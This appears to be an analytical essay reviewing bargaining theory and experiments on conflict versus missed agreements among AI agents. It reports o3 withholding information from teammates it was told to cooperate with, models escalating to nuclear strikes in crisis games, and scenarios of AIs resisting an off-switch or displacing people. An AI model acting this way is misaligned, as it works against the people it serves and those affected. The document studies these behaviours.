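Unlike overconfidence, this problem can lead to extremely destructive wars if the stakes last long enough. Suppose war would permanently destroy 90 percent of the resources. With two periods, attacking is worth only 0.16, and people choose peace. With a hundred periods, attacking is worth 8, while peace is worth about 3 (1 in the first period and 0.02 in each of the other 99). People who expect a lasting loss of power may therefore rationally start a war that ruins nearly everything. This seems to be the strongest case for the asymmetry claim among rational agents, since it doesn't require anyone to make a mistake.

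A gradual shift in power is easier to handle than a sudden one. Goldstein cites a later paper in which Fearon argues that rational agents can often reach bargains during continuous changes in power. AI is more worrying because its abilities may jump suddenly, or grow quickly once AI systems start improving their own successors. The parties may also struggle to compromise over an off-switch or an AI's right to improve itself, because any concession would change who is stronger.

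Goldstein also worries about how far a war would spread. Enemies sometimes limit a war without a formal agreement, for example by sparing each other's cities. AIs may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may be inside our cities. In his illustration, a side gets 0.4 if both limit the war, 0.1 if neither does, 0.3 if it alone escalates and 0 if only the other side escalates. With these numbers, a side should limit the war only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Such problems increase the loss from a war that has begun, but they don't make war more likely.

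Goldstein gives a convincing list of things that could go wrong, but he concludes that there is a "significant chance" of war without estimating a probability. Even if the usual causes of war would be worse between people and AI, as he claims, war could still be rare. His model may also apply only briefly if AI passes through the human range of abilities quickly.

People may also have better options than attacking. If they can halt AI development safely, as in Mohseni's model, the shift in power may lead to a forgone gain instead of a war. Goldstein recommends limiting the growth of AI abilities, measuring those abilities better, and increasing trade between people and AIs.

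### Conquest when machines do the work

Conquest brings little profit now, mainly because an invader can't easily take over the work of the people it conquers. That protection could disappear when machines do most of the work. This weakens the argument, made by some people, that powerful AIs will leave us alone for the same reason that powerful countries usually trade with weak ones instead of conquering them.

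Suppose a country produces 100 units, of which 70 depend on the willing work of its people. An invader they refuse to work for gets only 30, so a war that uses up 50 isn't worth fighting. If machines can do all the work, the invader can bring its own, take the full 100, and gain 50 from the same war. The same reasoning applies to human governments with AI systems as well as to AIs acting for themselves.

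A larger prize doesn't by itself prevent a deal, since the weaker side would usually rather hand over resources than lose them in a war. But it does mean that smaller errors about who would win can cause a war. Suppose each side would lose 20 units by fighting. If the prize is worth 30, two sides that are both certain of victory expect only 10 each from war, so they can still find a split they both prefer. If it is worth 100, they expect 80 each, and no split satisfies both. With a prize that large, the two sides need to overestimate their chances of winning by a combined total of just over 40 percentage points to start a war.

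There are several reasons to doubt that conquest would follow. The defender may have its own AI weapons, and an invader could wreck the chip factories it wants to capture. Mohseni discusses AI researcher Matthew Barnett's argument that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Growth might also mean that supporting people would take few resources, though Mohseni replies that an AI that doesn't care about people would have no reason to give up even those.

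The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that law could also protect people, who could live on income from their property if they and the AIs accepted the same laws. Mohseni thinks this doesn't solve the problem, because once people have no power of their own, they depend on whoever enforces those laws. If the enforcers are other AIs, people depend on how much those AIs care about them.

People could also lose their resources without a war. Mohseni points out that the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half, without any conflict, once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. An AI that can outbid people for land and energy may not need to fight them, so the argument about conquest gives a stronger reason to fear being outcompeted than to fear war.

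### How better commitment affects both sides

Agents can use the same ability to commit themselves to trades, threats and incompatible demands. Whether improving that ability helps therefore depends on how many otherwise missed deals it makes possible and how many conflicts it adds.

Suppose that better commitment turns a fraction g of all bargains from peaceful non-agreement into the best agreement, and turns another fraction h from peaceful non-agreement into conflict. On average the agents gain g × S and lose h × L, so they are better off if

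g × S > h × L.

In the earlier example where S is 10 and L is 990, rescuing 20 percent of all bargains adds 2 points. If better commitment also causes conflict in 0.1 percent of bargains, it loses 0.99 points and is still a net gain, but at 0.3 percent it loses 2.97 points and is a net loss. With S and L both at 500, rescuing 20 percent adds 100 points, so better commitment would be a net loss only if it caused conflict in more than 20 percent of bargains.

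If the extra conflicts replace good agreements, the loss from each is S + L instead of L. Better commitment could also prevent wars by letting agents make binding peace treaties. In that case, h might be negative and there would be no tradeoff.

Clifton doubts that making AIs better at commitment would reliably reduce the losses from conflict. Even if perfect commitment would prevent all wars caused by broken promises, a small improvement might make things worse, for example by encouraging agents to carry out threats more often. He says some of the Center on Long-Term Risk's internal models support this. It is hard to know how much weight to give the models without seeing them, but a simple example shows how a small improvement could make things worse.

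As threateners become more likely to follow through, the harm from the threats they carry out can rise before it falls. Suppose carrying out a threat would harm the target by 10 units. A third of targets would lose 3 units by giving in, another third would lose 5, and the rest would lose 8. If threateners follow through 10 percent of the time, refusing loses a target 1 unit on average, so everyone refuses and 10 percent of targets suffer the harm. If threateners follow through 40 percent of the time, refusing loses a target 4 units on average. The third who would lose only 3 units give in, the other two thirds refuse, and about 27 percent of all targets suffer the harm. If threateners always follow through, everyone gives in and nobody suffers the harm, but every target loses what the threatener demanded.

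Better information can also backfire. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes games between an attacker and a defender in which adding a well-informed AI leaves the defender worse off on average. The defender would do better if the AI could commit to revealing nothing, but if it can't commit, nobody would believe its promise to stay silent. Making AI agents easier to inspect could similarly expose weaknesses that their rivals didn't know about.

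### Published estimates

There doesn't seem to be a sound published estimate of the chance of catastrophic conflict between AI agents. The closest figures cover broader or different dangers.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent survey, in which 272 experts assessed 24 types of AI risk. The experts answered over three rounds in late 2025 and saw each other's reasoning between rounds. One type, "multi-agent risks", covered conflict, collusion, cascading failures and new security weaknesses. For each type, the average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 was above 5 percent, even if governments and companies took practical steps to prevent it.

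This doesn't mean that the experts put the probability of a war between AIs above 5 percent. Someone could give a high estimate because they worry about a chain of software failures. A catastrophe could also mean $100 billion in financial losses, which is tiny compared with the losses from the wars that the asymmetry claim is based on. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies. They also note that a forecasting tournament with a much stricter definition of catastrophe, about 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030.

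The same survey also covers a risk closer to a missed agreement. Without new safety measures, the experts saw a 16.6 percent chance that competition between AI developers or states would lead to catastrophe, mainly through the release of unsafe systems. With practical precautions, their estimate fell to 7 percent. We can't compare this directly with the figure for multi-agent risks, because the categories overlap and neither separates war from other failures. Still, failing to cooperate could be catastrophic even without fighting.

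An older questionnaire, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause. The median estimates for its five named scenarios were between 10 and 12.5 percent. One was a war that developments in AI had made possible, but in that scenario deliberate human actions, such as the use of nuclear or AI-enabled weapons, caused the catastrophe. Individual answers varied greatly, the scenarios overlapped, and those who ran the survey advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

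Multiplying these answers by an estimate of the overall danger doesn't give the probability of war between AI agents. With a 5 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 10 percent share for war would give 0.5 percent. But combining medians from two different groups of people doesn't produce either group's estimate, and the result would cover wars that people wage with AI rather than wars between AI agents. Records of past wars don't provide the probability either, because the agents, the weapons and the ability to make binding deals could all be different.

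The lack of a good estimate matters more for some versions of the asymmetry claim than for others. Suppose the chance of conflict in a bargain is somewhere between 0.01 and 5 percent, and 30 percent of bargains end in peaceful non-agreement. When S is 10 and L is 990, missed agreements add 3 points to the expected shortfall and conflict adds between 0.1 and 50, so either could be much larger. When S and L are both 500, missed agreements add 150 points and conflict adds at most 50, so the claim fails throughout the range.

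Someone who is unsure how likely conflict is should average over the possibilities, and the highest estimates then largely determine the result. If you are 90 percent confident that the chance of conflict is 0.01 percent, but give a 10 percent chance to its being 5 percent, your average is about 0.5 percent. That average is high enough to make the claim true when S is 10, even though you think the claim is probably false. The conclusion depends almost entirely on whether you give the 5 percent figure a tenth or a twentieth of your confidence, and no survey or model of war comes close to settling that. The frequency of missed agreements is just as uncertain, since nobody has measured how often advanced AI agents would walk away from a deal.

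## What experiments with present AI agents show

Researchers have put language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, into games where they can trade, break promises or attack each other. These games show how often present agents miss deals or escalate under rules the researchers chose. Nobody can yet observe advanced AI agents bargaining over wars or galaxies.

### Help that costs nothing

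In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model an easy job. The agents held 100 pieces of information between them, and each agent always had two tasks that needed four pieces each. A public list showed who held what, and an agent that sent a piece kept a copy. An agent earned $10,000 in simulated revenue for each task it finished, and neither earned nor lost anything by sending a piece. All the agents had instructions to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

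A simple program always asks for what it needs, sends what others request and submits finished tasks. It completes about 204 tasks over 20 rounds, and nearly all of them depend on sharing. If each agent starts with ten pieces, the chance that it already holds all four pieces for a given task is about 1 in 19,000. So the share of the 204 tasks that a model completes is almost exactly the share of the possible gains from cooperation that it captures.

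Yadav and colleagues tested eight models, with five runs of each condition. In one variation, the system automatically requested every missing piece, so the agents mainly had to decide whether to reply. In another, it automatically answered every request. The researchers also tried three remedies: spelling out the best steps, paying a $1,000 bonus for each piece sent, and hiding other agents' revenue along with some public messages and the agent's own earlier notes. The table gives the percentage of the 204 tasks that each model completed. (The last three columns apply the changes that Yadav and colleagues report to the first column.)

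| Model | Original game | Automatic requests | Automatic replies | Steps spelled out | Bonus for sending | Less information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 | 55 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 | 82 | 67 | 58 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 | 32 |
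| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 | 12 |
| Average | 41 | 53 | 71 | 56 | 53 | 47 |

On average, the models missed 59 percent of the available gains in a game where no agent had anything to lose by helping. They failed for different reasons. GPT-4.1-mini did badly even when the system answered all its requests, so it probably couldn't do the job. OpenAI's o3 reached 95 percent when the system answered requests but only 15 percent when the system made them, which suggests it could do the job but didn't share. Its private notes support this. In 39 percent of them, it wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and it called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such language.

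The evidence is weaker for o3-mini, which Yadav and colleagues also classify as withholding. In the original game it answered about 95 percent of requests, and the group completed half the tasks. The group completed only 17 percent when the system took over the requests. A fixed habit of withholding can't explain this drop. The automatic requests may have changed how the agents behaved, for example by giving them too many messages to deal with.

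Spelling out the steps raised the average from 41 to 56 percent. A bonus of a tenth of a task's value for each piece almost tripled o3's result. Hiding information helped most models but hurt Claude Sonnet 4, which may have used that information to coordinate. None of the remedies came close to capturing the entire surplus for every model, but small changes recovered some of the missed gains.

Yadav and colleagues compared the results with each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, and found a correlation of 0.16. With only eight models, that is no evidence that more capable models cooperate either more or less than weaker ones, although the paper's title suggests they cooperate less.

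### Contracts that a program enforces

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that each aimed to maximise their own score, unlike the agents in the task game, which were meant to share an objective. Two copies of a model cross a small board of red and blue squares, and entering a square uses up a chip of its colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, so they often need each other's help. Reaching the goal is worth 20 points, and each leftover chip is worth 5.

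In the main version, players can't swap chips directly. They promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, and can break those promises. Across six models, players failed to make 32 percent of the promised payments, either on purpose or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for Qwen-3-30B.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. The most successful type of contract listed the squares that each player would pay for, and a program made the payments automatically. On 80 boards, these contracts raised the average joint score from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. GPT-4.1 played each board five times, but most models played each board only once under each set of rules, so their individual results are less reliable than the overall average.

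These percentages overstate how much the agents cooperated, because players could earn many of the points alone. Both players could reach the goal without help on a quarter of the boards, only one could on half, and neither could on a quarter. Players who took the shortest routes and never dealt with each other would get 50 percent of the maximum joint score. The other 50 percent is the cooperative surplus, of which the agents captured about 54 percent without contracts and 78 percent with them. Some of the shortfall may have come from bad navigation rather than bad bargaining.

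A less precise contract could be worse than none. In another version, the agents' natural-language negotiation served as the contract, and a separate language model decided which moves it covered. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 46 percent of the time with these contracts, compared with 61 percent without a contract and 79 percent with a contract run by a program. Both types of contract covered only about 1.3 squares per player, although each player needed two chips from the other. The players therefore had to make more deals, but they proposed only about half as many with the natural-language contracts. When they refused a deal, they usually gave the existing contract as the reason.

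On boards where only one player needed help, program-run contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68 percent but did not significantly change the stronger player's. Without contracts, no pair on these boards found a deal that left both players better off than playing alone. This kind of cooperation might not last, because a stronger agent that gains nothing from helping may stop.

This experiment shows that binding promises can rescue deals that agents would otherwise miss. But the contracts covered only payments for moves or transfers of points, so players couldn't use them to commit to attacking each other. The experiment therefore estimates the benefit of better commitment but not the harm from any conflicts it might add. The game's program also enforced the contracts, while real agents would have to find an enforcer they both trusted.

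### Agents trained separately

Both experiments used copies of the same model, which may make cooperation look easier than it would be between agents from rival companies. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes earlier work that illustrates the problem. In 2021, Stastny and colleagues studied learning agents trained with LOLA, a method in which each agent takes into account how its behaviour will affect what the other learns.

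In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players do well if both cooperate, but each is tempted to cheat. The trained agents cooperated even with partners from a different training run. They did much worse in a repeated version of Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two people want to attend a concert together but disagree about which one. In that game, agents from separate training runs often reached an outcome that was worse for both than another they could have reached.

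The Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious way to cooperate, while Bach or Stravinsky has several. One agent may have learned to insist on Bach and the other on Stravinsky, or the two may have different ideas of a fair way to take turns. Stastny and colleagues proposed a partial solution in which developers train policies for several ideas of fairness and the agents follow an agreed procedure to choose among them.

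The newer experiments don't show whether language models have overcome this problem. Wyse and colleagues leave games between different models to future work. The task game had only one sensible way to cooperate, so even perfect results wouldn't have shown that agents could settle a dispute over which of several fair deals to choose. Agents that different developers trained to want different agreements could therefore miss larger gains than the agents in these experiments did.

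### Simulated nuclear crises

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises early research on escalation, including a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases the resulting arms races ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a more elaborate study, cast GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games in total. On every turn, both leaders announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve games had a deadline written into the scenario, and the other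 nine could last up to 40 turns.

At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear posturing. In 16 games, at least one side went as far as threatening strategic nuclear strikes, and three games reached all-out nuclear war. No leader chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. After one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be as mild as raising an alert, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

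Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behavior a great deal. It used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its win rate was zero without a deadline and 75 percent with one. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the entire change. Still, a developer who tested GPT-5.2 only in the games without deadlines would have thought it far more restrained than it was in the others.

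The rules gave an agent that wanted to win good reason to escalate. When one side chose a more aggressive action than the other, it gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was larger. A side won outright if it got far enough ahead. One side's territorial gain was always the other's loss, so no agreement could give both a better score. Fighting also used up each side's forces, but the number of people who died didn't affect who won. The rules can't fully explain the agents' behavior, though, since GPT-5.2 often held back even when it was losing.

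Accidents also pushed the games towards war. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of turning into one that was up to three steps more severe, and no accident made an action milder. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents in the 21 games. In two of the three all-out nuclear wars, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action and an accident escalated it. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. The results therefore mix the models' choices with escalation that the simulation added, although accidents also happen in real crises.

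The headline figure of 95 percent is also a share of games, not of decisions. According to the LessWrong post, even the most aggressive model chose battlefield nuclear strikes on military targets, or something more severe, in at most 11 percent of its actions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A leader with an independent 11 percent chance of choosing such an action on each turn would do so at least once in about 85 percent of 16-turn games. So a fairly low rate per decision can still make nuclear use very likely over a long crisis. Any estimate of the chance of conflict per bargain therefore depends on whether a bargain means one decision or an entire dispute.

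Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games like Payne's provide data on language models, not on how people would act in a crisis. This is an important objection to using the games to predict human wars, but a much weaker one when the question is about AI agents. Their explanation of the escalation, that models learn it from published writing on nuclear strategy, matters more here. That writing covers threats and resolve at length but contains little about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. If they are right, the escalation isn't a general feature of intelligent agents, and training on different texts could make later models more restrained.

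### The same model in a different test

Jensen and colleagues used a much simpler method on a far larger scale. They wrote 151 situations involving nuclear policy and varied the country the model was advising and the framing of the danger. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons.

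In the study by Jensen and colleagues, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended either threatening or using them in 8 to 23 percent of answers. GPT-5.2, which was in both studies, used nuclear weapons in 64 percent of Payne's games but almost never recommended them in this study. Some of the difference arises because Payne's figure counts games and the other counts individual decisions. But an independent 2 percent chance per turn would lead to nuclear use in only about 28 percent of 16-turn games, so the set-up probably matters too. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation, with no opponent to respond and no game to win.

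The models' answers were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues gave a model the same crisis prompt five times with the options reordered, it gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of prompts. For 24 percent, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea but only 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this gap could reflect real differences in the countries' policies. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by up to 8 percentage points.

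The same study includes something close to a missed agreement: 25 scenarios in which models had to decide whether a country should cooperate with an arms control agreement. They recommended against it 41 to 72 percent of the time, depending on the model. These rates probably overstate how often models would turn down a deal, because the models could only answer yes or no. In a small follow-up that added a "none of the above" option, the models chose that option in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and each time proposed cooperating under certain conditions.

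A naive comparison of war with missed agreements would use these rates directly. If models use nuclear weapons in 2 percent of cases and refuse agreements in 41 percent, there is about one nuclear attack for every 20 refusals. By the break-even rule, conflict would then account for more of the expected shortfall if the shortfall from a nuclear war, measured against the best outcome, were more than 20 times that from a refused agreement. Many people would say that it is, and conclude that the asymmetry claim is true.

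But the crises and the arms control decisions are separate scenarios, and the researchers chose how many of each to write and how dangerous to make them. The agents would probably have launched fewer nuclear attacks in calmer crises and refused fewer treaties if the terms had been more attractive. To estimate how often either failure would happen in the world, we would also need to know how often agents will face each kind of situation.

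### From simulated stakes to real ones

None of these experiments gives the same agents a realistic choice between a beneficial deal, walking away and a destructive fight. Agents in the trading games can miss out on gains, but they can't go to war. (In the task game, an agent could get another agent fined by sending false information, but it couldn't do much worse than that.) Payne's games include war, but no deal in them improves both sides' scores. Combining a rate from the trading games with one from Payne's games would mean comparing different agents, goals and rules.

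The experiments also can't show how large the losses or gains would be, because their designers chose the amounts. Yadav and colleagues set the value of a task at $10,000 and could just as easily have set it at $10 million, so the share of the surplus that agents miss is informative but the dollar amount isn't. Payne's simulated wars show that agents sometimes choose nuclear escalation, but they don't estimate the resulting damage.

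The agents might also act differently in a simulated crisis than in a real one, because they may treat it as a game or as fiction. They could be more aggressive because the goal is to win, or more restrained because their developers trained them to sound peaceful. Payne suspects that such training explains GPT-5.2's restraint in the open-ended games, but can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's training data. Comparisons with humans would help, but Jensen and colleagues didn't collect any. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

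Prompts affect the results too much for any single rate to be a reliable forecast. A few lines of instructions doubled GPT-5-mini's output in the task game. Touchent, cited by Jensen and colleagues, found that some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Companies and governments will give their agents instructions, tools and goals that none of these experiments included, and may change them after the first serious failure.

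Some evidence suggests that a developer's models behave similarly from one generation to the next. In an earlier tournament based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, Payne and a co-author found that Google's models were ruthless, OpenAI's were highly cooperative and Anthropic's were flexible. Payne sees similar patterns in the nuclear games, which used newer models. But the two studies used different kinds of game, and GPT-5.2's change under deadlines shows how much a single model can vary. The models in all these studies are also behind the best ones available in October 2026.

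Some of the failures seem more likely to disappear than others. If GPT-4.1-mini missed gains because it couldn't keep track of its tasks, more capable models should miss fewer. It is less clear that greater ability would fix o3's failure, since o3 could already do the job and still withheld information. Better ways for agents to commit themselves could prevent many of the broken promises in these games, but would also make threats more credible.

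A more useful experiment would let pairs of agents from different developers reach any of the three outcomes, and vary how much both would lose in a fight. Researchers could test whether the agents make fewer incompatible demands as the potential losses grow, as the countries do in the game between Aliceland and Bobbesia. The losses would still be simulated, but the results would show whether the agents become careful enough to offset the greater damage.
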